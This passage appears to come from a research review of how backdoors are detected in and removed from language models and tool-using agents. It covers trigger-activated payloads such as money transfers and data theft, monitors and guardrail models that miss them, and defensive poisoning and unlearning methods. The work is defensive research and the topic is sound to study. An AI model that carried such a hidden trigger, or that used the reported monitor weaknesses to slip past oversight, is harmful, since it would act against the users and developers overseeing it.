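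$$\text{scores}_\ell \approx W_U\, \bar{J}_\ell\, h_\ell$$

The highest-scoring tokens at each layer give a rough picture of what the model is about to output. Huang and colleagues show the top ten tokens at the start of the agent's reply for three cases. In all three, the backdoor made the agent transfer money when the user connected from a certain block of network addresses.

- With a triggering address, tokens related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model, and the agent made the transfer.
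- With an ordinary address, the agent behaved normally, but trigger-related tokens stayed prominent until the final layer.
- After further fine-tuning had removed the harmful behaviour, the agent also behaved normally with the triggering address. Tokens for the normal reply dominated the final layers, but traces of the trigger-related ones remained.

The ordinary-address case is the most interesting for a defender because it suggests that a backdoor might show up on inputs without the trigger. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the three cases are selected illustrations and the lens has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. The figure also doesn't include an untouched model for comparison, so we can't tell how unusual those tokens are.

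Huang and colleagues also averaged the Jacobian over 64 to 160 examples from the data used to install and remove the backdoors, whereas the original method used about 1,000 ordinary pretraining examples. An outside defender wouldn't have the attacker's data, and a lens built from it may be better at showing the backdoor than one built from ordinary text. Some of the tokens may also belong to the fixed phrase that these agents wrote when they detected the trigger, and a backdoor trained without such a phrase might be harder to see.

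### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A defender who could recover the trigger from the model could confirm the backdoor with ordinary testing. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for models with public weights. AI News reports that the scanner needs neither the trigger nor the payload in advance. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their training data and show unusual patterns of attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each earlier token. Microsoft's security team told The Hacker News (2026) that the scanner uses three measurable signals and has a low false-positive rate.

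One part of the approach is to let the model generate text without a prompt, in the hope that it reproduces some of the poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by messages that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor because it showed no obsession.

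This was a hard case for the scanner because the trigger was a topic and a tone rather than a fixed string that could be memorised. The test also covered only the sampling step. Generating more text would produce more hits, perhaps 20 in 10,000, but someone who didn't know what to look for would still have to recognise them. The paper's scoring method ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise.

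A defender might not need the exact trigger to set off a backdoor. The study of neuron pruning found that other words also activated its backdoors. However, similar phrases mostly failed to activate Souly and colleagues' backdoor. An attacker can probably make a trigger more precise, and so harder to find by approximation, by including many phrases similar to the trigger in the training data, each with a normal response.

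Tool-using agents present another difficulty because their training loss usually covers only the assistant's turns. They are trained to write the payload but not the tool result or system prompt that contains the trigger, so sampling from a backdoored agent may be more likely to produce the attacker's server address than the trigger. The address would still be a valuable clue. Boisvert and colleagues name the Microsoft research as a starting point for future detectors designed for agents. The tests of probes, autoencoders and sampling described above all used backdoors that changed a model's text, while Watch the Weights and the Jacobian lens have both been tested on tool calls.

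### Behavioural signs

In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda and colleagues suggest two warning signs that a tester could look for without inspecting the model's weights or activations. One is what the model writes when it has access to sensitive tools and the sampling temperature is raised above 1.2. They argue that a backdoored model becomes worse at hiding its intentions under these conditions.

Their data gives little support for this. They report how often replies revealed the upload on average, but not how the rate changed with temperature. The averages amount to about four replies before reinforcement learning and three after, out of nearly 1,900 each time. Most of these were mistakes in answers about system logs, not confessions. The trigger date was present in all of these trials, so a tester who didn't know about it would not have seen even these few.

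A tester who didn't know the trigger would have to rely on the payload appearing without it, which after reinforcement learning happened mainly at low temperatures. The highest rate was 2.2% (two of 89 requests), at a temperature of 0.1. Varying the date in the system prompt would have been far more effective for this backdoor. Testers can also vary other fields that a harness fills in, such as the user's location, though they can't try every possible value.

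#### A drop in TruthfulQA

The other proposed sign is a lower score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Benchmark | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HellaSwag | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that training a model to deceive, even under one condition, makes it less truthful in general. But nearly all of the drop in its truthfulness score came during supervised fine-tuning, before they began rewarding the model for concealment. The model's score also fell on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage and is unrelated to deception. Fine-tuning a small model heavily on terminal commands might lower both scores even without a backdoor.

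The cause of the drop is unclear because *Sleeper Cell* doesn't include a control model fine-tuned on only the benign conversations. In *SilentCall*, which did include such a control, the backdoored and control models were indistinguishable on alignment benchmarks. A large unexplained drop is still a reason to look more closely at a downloaded model, but it is poor evidence of a backdoor in particular.

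### Judging the agent's actions

A defender can also check only what the model does. Boisvert and colleagues used three versions of GPT-5 to judge whether their agents' actions were safe. Each cell gives the share of malicious actions caught, then the share of harmless actions flagged.

| Judge | Web browsing | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% / 0% | 87.5% / 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89.2% |
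| GPT-5 | 29.1% / 0% | 23.1% / 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini made no errors on the web tasks. On the customer service tasks, it missed every malicious action and flagged most of the harmless ones, so it did worse than random guessing. The largest model was worse than the smallest at catching attacks in both settings, which is hard to explain.

Boisvert and colleagues again point to context to explain the gap between the two benchmarks. That is probably right, but the judges' instructions may also explain some of it. Data theft was the payload in both settings, but only the web judge's instructions listed attempts to steal data among the things to look for. Running both benchmarks with the same instructions would show how much of the gap comes from the wording. The customer-service tests may also have been small, since 87.5% and 23.1% match 7 out of 8 and 3 out of 13.

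Guardrail models were poor at screening training data and did little better as live monitors. The researchers set up two of them, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, to stop a task whenever an observation or action looked unsafe. On the heavily poisoned web agent, LlamaFirewall reduced attack success from 100% to 93.9%, and Granite Guardian reduced it to 95.2%. On the equivalent retail agent, attack success stayed at 100% with both.

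Pallakonda and colleagues recommend a narrower check, in which a trusted model compares each tool call's arguments with the user's request and stops the call if, for example, it contains a storage address the user didn't ask for. They also recommend asking a person to approve sensitive commands. These checks could stop a payload whatever its trigger, but would probably miss a subtle payload, such as a shopping agent's preference for one brand.

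Blocking a call doesn't remove the backdoor or identify its trigger, but the developer still has a record of a context that activated the backdoor. They might be able to narrow down the trigger by deleting parts of that context and rerunning the model, and could then test for it directly.

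## Removing a backdoor by further fine-tuning

Someone who has downloaded a suspect model doesn't know the backdoor's trigger, so they can't use the most direct fix, which is to show the model the trigger many times and train it to respond normally. They can instead plant a second backdoor, with a trigger they choose, and then train that one away. In several experiments this also removed the attacker's backdoor, though not every time.

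### When the defender knows the trigger

A defender who has found the trigger may not need to retrain the model. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) estimate the direction in which the trigger pushes the model's activations, then edit the weights to suppress that direction. They report 0% attack success after the edit on backdoors that insert code.

If the defender does retrain, the result depends on what the model learns to do in place of the payload. Gradient ascent, a common method, only makes the payload less probable after the trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) shows that in a text classifier, each step of gradient ascent raises the score of every label except the attacker's, in proportion to the probability the classifier already gives each one. The trigger may therefore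 produce a different wrong label instead of the attacker's. The paper's method trains the model to make the same prediction with and without the trigger.

### Planting a second backdoor

When the defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, the defence has two steps. In defensive poisoning, the defender trains the suspect model to give a chosen response to a chosen trigger. In decontamination, the defender trains it to respond normally to that trigger. The defender hopes the model handles this backdoor and the attacker's similarly enough that the second step disables both.

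Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, tested this on chat models whose backdoor made them begin answers with a pointless interjection. Their defender trains the model to answer two new triggers with a fixed neutral sentence. An extra term in the loss pulls the activations for the two triggers together in the final layer:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in k} \left( \lVert h_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 + \lVert h_i - \mu_{k'} \rVert^2 \right)$$

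Here $h_i$ is the activation for example $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average activation over the $n_k$ examples with trigger $k$, and $k'$ is the other trigger. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when either trigger appears.

After the first step, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce the defender's neutral sentence. Lin and colleagues call this answer overwriting. It would explain why the second step works, since training the model not to give the defender's sentence can then affect both triggers.

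Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, start the defence earlier. Their defender is a developer about to fine-tune on 52,000 examples, 20% of which an attacker has poisoned. The developer adds four defensive triggers, each in 1% of the examples and each paired with its own string of random words. After training on this mixture, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and minimises:

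$$-\log P_{\theta}(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \frac{P_{\theta}(y \mid x_d)}{P_{\theta}(y_d \mid x_d)} \right)$$

The first term keeps the model giving the correct answer $y$ to an ordinary instruction $x$. In the second term, $x_d$ is the same instruction with a defensive trigger added, $y_d$ is the string of random words, and $\sigma$ is a function that increases with its input. This term rewards the model for preferring the correct answer over the random words, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

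Both studies also tried ordinary clean fine-tuning on the same backdoored models. The table gives average attack success.

| Study and model | Before defence | After clean fine-tuning | After the two-step defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |
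| Kim and Lee, Llama 2 7B | 88.5% | 72.3% | 1.4% |
| Kim and Lee, Qwen3 8B | 66.4% | 46.9% | 0.5% |

The first three rows are averages over three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph). The last two rows are averages over four kinds of trigger and two payloads (insulting replies and refusals to answer).

The defence was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure. Lin and colleagues still measured 23.07% attack success after both steps. In Kim and Lee's experiments, the defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary instructions. Defended Qwen3 8B models answered 77% to 89% of them correctly, compared with 90% for a model trained on clean data.

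#### How the defence can backfire

Kim and Lee found that the results depended heavily on the choice of defensive backdoor. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, attack success for insulting replies was at most 0.5% with four defensive triggers, but between 38.5% and 97.2% with six. The six-trigger version raised one attack's success rate from 7.3% with no defence to 78.9%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many pairs of triggers and responses teach the model a general rule that anything odd in the input calls for a special response.

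The defence also worked poorly when ordinary sentences replaced the random words. Attack success in Llama 2 was still between 10.6% and 80.3%, depending on the trigger and payload. A tool call is a well-formed output, not a string of random words, so this result gives some reason to doubt that the defence would carry over to agents.

Their evidence that the two backdoors merge inside the model is mixed. After defensive poisoning, they measured how far the defensive triggers moved the model's activations along the directions associated with the attacker's trigger. The overlap was far greater than expected for random directions. But for one backdoor triggered by an inserted word, a made-up word that the model had not been trained on overlapped slightly more (46.5%) than the defensive triggers did (42.6%). Some of the overlap may therefore be a response to any unusual word.

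A related method keeps the defensive backdoor instead of removing it. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give safe answers in a new format when a harmless trigger is present, then adds that trigger to every input. In a sentiment classifier built on Qwen3, this cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 0.33% and another's to 13.82%. The method requires the poisoned training data, so it doesn't help someone who has only the finished model.

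### The two steps on a tool-using agent

Huang and colleagues tested the two-step defence on agents that call tools. All their agents are versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran every test on AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers are three cities, one block of network addresses, four languages and one formal writing style. The seven payloads include deleting files, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money.

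Each experiment starts with an agent that has one backdoor. The researchers fine-tune the agent on traces that install a second backdoor, then measure how it responds to the original trigger. The 115 experiments exclude 13 pairs of backdoors that shared a trigger or a payload, because a real defender could match either only by luck.

The paper describes the defensive backdoor as having a harmless response, but both payloads in each pair it lists come from the same set of seven harmful actions. A real defender would presumably choose a harmless response, and the experiments don't show whether that would work equally well.

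#### What 56% is a percentage of

Defensive poisoning alone erased the original backdoor in 56 of the 100 experiments where the defensive backdoor was installed. The introduction lists the other 44 outcomes as 19 rerouted, 10 partial and 15 persistent. The abstract reports that about 56% of the original backdoors were erased across 115 experiments, but according to the appendix, that percentage leaves out 15 experiments in which the defensive backdoor failed to install. With those included, the share erased is 49%.

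Leaving out the failures is reasonable, since defenders can test their own trigger and try again if it fails. The classification of the other 100 is harder to interpret because the paper gives two sets of rules for it.

| Outcome | Rule using the agent's recorded actions | Rule using the benchmark's own checks | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original payload in at most 5% of triggered trials, and no rerouting | Original payload in under 5% of trials, with or without the trigger | 56 |
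| Rerouted | Original trigger produces the defensive payload in over 15% of trials | Original payload in at most 5% of triggered trials, but recognition phrase in at least 50% | 19 |
| Partial | Anything else | Anything else | 10 |
| Persistent | Original payload in over 15% of triggered trials | Original payload in at least 50% of triggered trials | 15 |

The recognition phrase is the fixed phrase that these agents write when they detect a trigger. According to the appendix, the counts follow the rule based on the benchmark's checks, and the detailed results are consistent with this. The main text, however, implies that the counts follow the rule based on recorded actions.

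The benchmark rule counts a backdoor as "rerouted" whenever the agent still announces the trigger but doesn't carry out the original payload. The original trigger produced the defensive payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. In some of the others it never did, so the agent announced a trigger and did nothing harmful. Some backdoors counted as "erased" had really been rerouted, because the agent no longer announced the trigger but the original trigger now set off the defensive payload. The rule also counts a backdoor that still works 40% of the time as "partial".

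#### Whose traces taught the backdoor

Whether the original backdoor survived also seemed to depend on which teacher model had produced its poisoned traces. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived defensive poisoning with 54% to 77% attack success, reinstalled them using traces from a different teacher, and repeated the defence. Both versions of each backdoor worked 100% of the time before the defence, but the defence erased four of the five new ones.

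They treat this as a tendency, and their selection of these five is another reason for caution. They chose the five that had survived most strongly, so some might have done worse on a second attempt even with the same teacher. Repeating the experiment with the original teacher would show how much of the change was due to chance.

### What decontamination added

In the second step, Huang and colleagues trained the agents on traces that contained the defensive trigger but no harmful action. They tried two versions of these traces. In one, the agent does the user's task without mentioning the trigger. In the other, it writes the recognition phrase, declines the harmful action and carries on with the task.

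The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and in 14 of 18 with the second. This difference could easily be due to chance. The defensive backdoor was gone in 37 of the 40 runs and worked 1% to 2% of the time in the other three. For agents trained simply to do the task, the completion rate on ordinary tasks was about 4 percentage points lower.

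These results are encouraging, but 21 of 22 is not the removal rate for backdoors that survive defensive poisoning, because the 40 runs over-represent original backdoors that had already stopped persisting after that first step. This left less for decontamination to remove. The paper's diagram of the whole process does show decontamination removing nearly all the backdoors that remained.

The tests are also small. The banking set has 16 tasks, so for most triggers an attack success rate below 5% on that set means no successes. An agent that still produced the payload 10% of the time would have about an 18% chance of never producing it in 16 independent trials.

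### Recognising a trigger without acting on it

The recognition phrase splits these backdoors into two stages. The agent detects the trigger and writes the phrase, then produces the payload. Since the payload appears only after the phrase, its probability given the trigger $t$ is:

$$P(\text{payload} \mid t) = P(\text{phrase} \mid t) \times P(\text{payload} \mid t, \text{phrase})$$

The attack stops if either factor is zero. Training the agent to recognise the trigger and decline reduces only the second factor. Huang and colleagues highlight three models in which the agent still wrote the phrase every time it saw the defensive trigger but never carried out the payload. This fits their Jacobian lens results, in which traces of trigger-related words remained after the harmful behaviour had gone.

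An attack success rate of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent has forgotten its trigger. An agent that still recognises the trigger is safe as long as its response to the trigger is harmless. It might relearn a harmful response faster than an agent that had forgotten the trigger, but the experiments did not test that.

#### Triggers from the same family

The two stages may also explain why one kind of defensive trigger worked better than the rest. When the original and defensive triggers came from the same family, such as two different languages, the defence always erased or rerouted the original backdoor.

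All the triggers in a family share one recognition phrase. Suppose the original backdoor makes the agent delete a file when the user writes in French, and the defender installs a second backdoor that makes it transfer money when the user writes in Arabic. Training on the defender's traces makes the agent follow the phrase shared by language triggers with a transfer. A French request still produces that phrase, so the agent now transfers money instead of deleting the file.

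The rerouted cases support this explanation. When both triggers came from the same family, the original trigger produced the defensive payload in 58% of trials on average, compared with 23% when the families differed. The defensive trigger almost never produced the original payload.

This pattern could be tested in only two of the four families, because the address and writing-style families contain one trigger each and so have no pairs to compare. The pattern may also come from the shared phrase and have little to do with natural similarity between languages or between cities. Repeating the experiment with a different phrase for each trigger would show whether it does.

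If the pattern held for real backdoors, a defender could try one defensive trigger from each likely family. But Kim and Lee's result with six triggers is a reason not to install them all at once.

### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can install more than one backdoor, and Huang and colleagues tested models with two, three or four. Defensive poisoning alone erased 28 of the 78 original backdoors in these models (36%), compared with 56 of 100 in models with only one. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partial rather than at full strength. The researchers suggest that backdoors learned together reinforce one another.

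In some models, at least one original backdoor survived defensive poisoning. Decontamination, which trains away the defensive backdoor, still left the original backdoors with attack success below 5% in 19 of 21 such cases.

A defender who has discovered one of the attacker's triggers, perhaps because a monitor blocked a call, can skip defensive poisoning and train the model to respond normally to that trigger. In experiments, this always removed the targeted backdoor and also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%).

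| Backdoors in the model | Sets tested | Other backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 of 36 |

Training away a known trigger based on a city, a language or the writing style almost always removed the model's other backdoors too. Training away the network-address trigger helped least, and in one model it left a money-transfer backdoor triggered by French working 100% of the time. A developer who finds and removes one backdoor should therefore not assume that the model has no others.

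### Why this can work when clean fine-tuning fails

It seems odd that training on an unrelated trigger removed backdoors in these experiments, when backdoors in the other experiments survived training on thousands of clean examples.

A likely explanation is that clean data usually doesn't show the model how to respond to a trigger, while decontamination data shows normal behaviour after a trigger the model has learned to obey. The model could learn from this to ignore that particular trigger, or something broader, such as to carry on with the task when a signal of that kind appears. In the toy log-odds model, clean data changes only $a$, but decontamination could also reduce the attacker's $b$ if the attacker's trigger and the decontamination trigger share part of it.

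This is an inference, since no study of agents has tested it directly. The best evidence comes from text models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models, each with eight backdoors. The triggers made the model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write in capitals or lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. The study then removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one.

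A control model was trained in the same way but on text without any triggers, and its backdoors kept working. Removing the backdoors therefore depended on the 1% of training samples that contained a trigger. However, the runs lasted only 20 updates, so the control doesn't show what much longer training without triggers would do.

Bouger and colleagues installed all eight backdoors together in most of their models, whereas a defender would start with a model that an attacker had already backdoored. The Gaperon model family comes closer to that situation because its developers had put in the language backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added a lower-case backdoor to it, and training that backdoor away also weakened the older language ones.

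#### When removing one backdoor leaves another

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were a clear exception, and still worked nearly all the time after backdoors of other kinds were removed. A tool-call payload is also usually a fixed string, so it may be more like these sentences than like a switch to French. However, Huang and colleagues' backdoors also had fixed payloads, and decontamination removed most of those backdoors. In their backdoors, the model announced the trigger and then acted, and this shared pattern may have made removal spread more easily.

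Bouger and colleagues tried to explain when removal spreads by comparing how two rounds of training, $i$ and $j$, change a model's activations:

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_{\ell} \left| \bar{d}_i^{\,(\ell)} - \bar{d}_j^{\,(\ell)} \right|$$

The term $\bar{d}_i^{\,(\ell)}$ is the average change that training $i$ makes to the activation of component $\ell$ on inputs with a given trigger. A low total distance means the two rounds of training changed each component by similar amounts. The target backdoor usually stopped working when removing another backdoor changed the model in much the same way as removing the target directly would have. The average rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success was 0.93 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

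The measure may partly reflect the result it is meant to explain, because two models that have both stopped responding to a trigger are likely to process inputs containing it in similar ways, whatever caused them to stop. Calculating the measure also requires knowing the target trigger, so a defender couldn't use it to check for an unknown backdoor.

#### Ordinary forgetting

Some of the backdoor erasure in agents may come from the substantial further fine-tuning that defensive poisoning involves, rather than from its triggers. Half of Huang and colleagues' traces in that step were benign, and Zhan and colleagues' coding agents lost most of their backdoors after clean fine-tuning alone. Huang and colleagues report no run in which a backdoored agent received the same amount of training on clean traces only, so we cannot tell how many of the 56 erased backdoors would have disappeared anyway.

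A better experiment would start with copies of one backdoored agent and give each the same amount of one treatment: clean fine-tuning, defensive poisoning alone, or defensive poisoning followed by decontamination. If the inference is right, poisoning followed by decontamination should remove more backdoors than clean fine-tuning, especially those built to withstand later fine-tuning.

Decontamination could also fail the way adversarial training seemed to in *Sleeper Agents*, by teaching a model to ignore the defender's trigger but still respond to the attacker's. The fixed-sentence backdoors behaved much like this.

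### How far the agent results reach

All of Huang and colleagues' results come from one 8-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. The defender in these experiments also had some advantages that a real one would lack, since its traces came from the same simulated environment as the attacker's and had the same format. A real defender might not know the attacker's harness or the tasks the attacker trained the model on.

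The triggers also all appeared in the system prompt or the user's own message, so the experiments don't cover a keyword in a file or hidden text on a web page. Bouger and colleagues found some sign that the form of a trigger matters. When they changed one trigger from rare words to a row of emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Removal had not transferred especially well between these two backdoors before the change, so the test is far from decisive.

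The defence's biggest limitation is probably its reliance on a recognition phrase, which gives it a common step to act on. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents learned their backdoor without any such phrase in the training data, so a defensive backdoor would have no set phrase to take over. Some attackers have a reason to include one, because Syros and colleagues' coding backdoors mostly failed in unfamiliar repositories when they lacked written reasoning about the trigger. No one has reported using the two-step defence on a tool-calling backdoor without such a phrase.

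An attacker who expects this defence could also prepare for it. Installing several backdoors already helps, and Bouger and colleagues warn that attackers might design backdoors that can be removed only by changing the model in ways that common removal training does not.

The defender can't directly check whether the procedure removed the attacker's backdoor, because measuring it requires the trigger, which they don't have. They can check only that their own backdoor appeared and then disappeared. In 5 of Huang and colleagues' 40 decontamination runs, the original backdoor's attack success didn't fall below 5%. A defender in one of those runs could have seen their own backdoor disappear and concluded that the model was safe.
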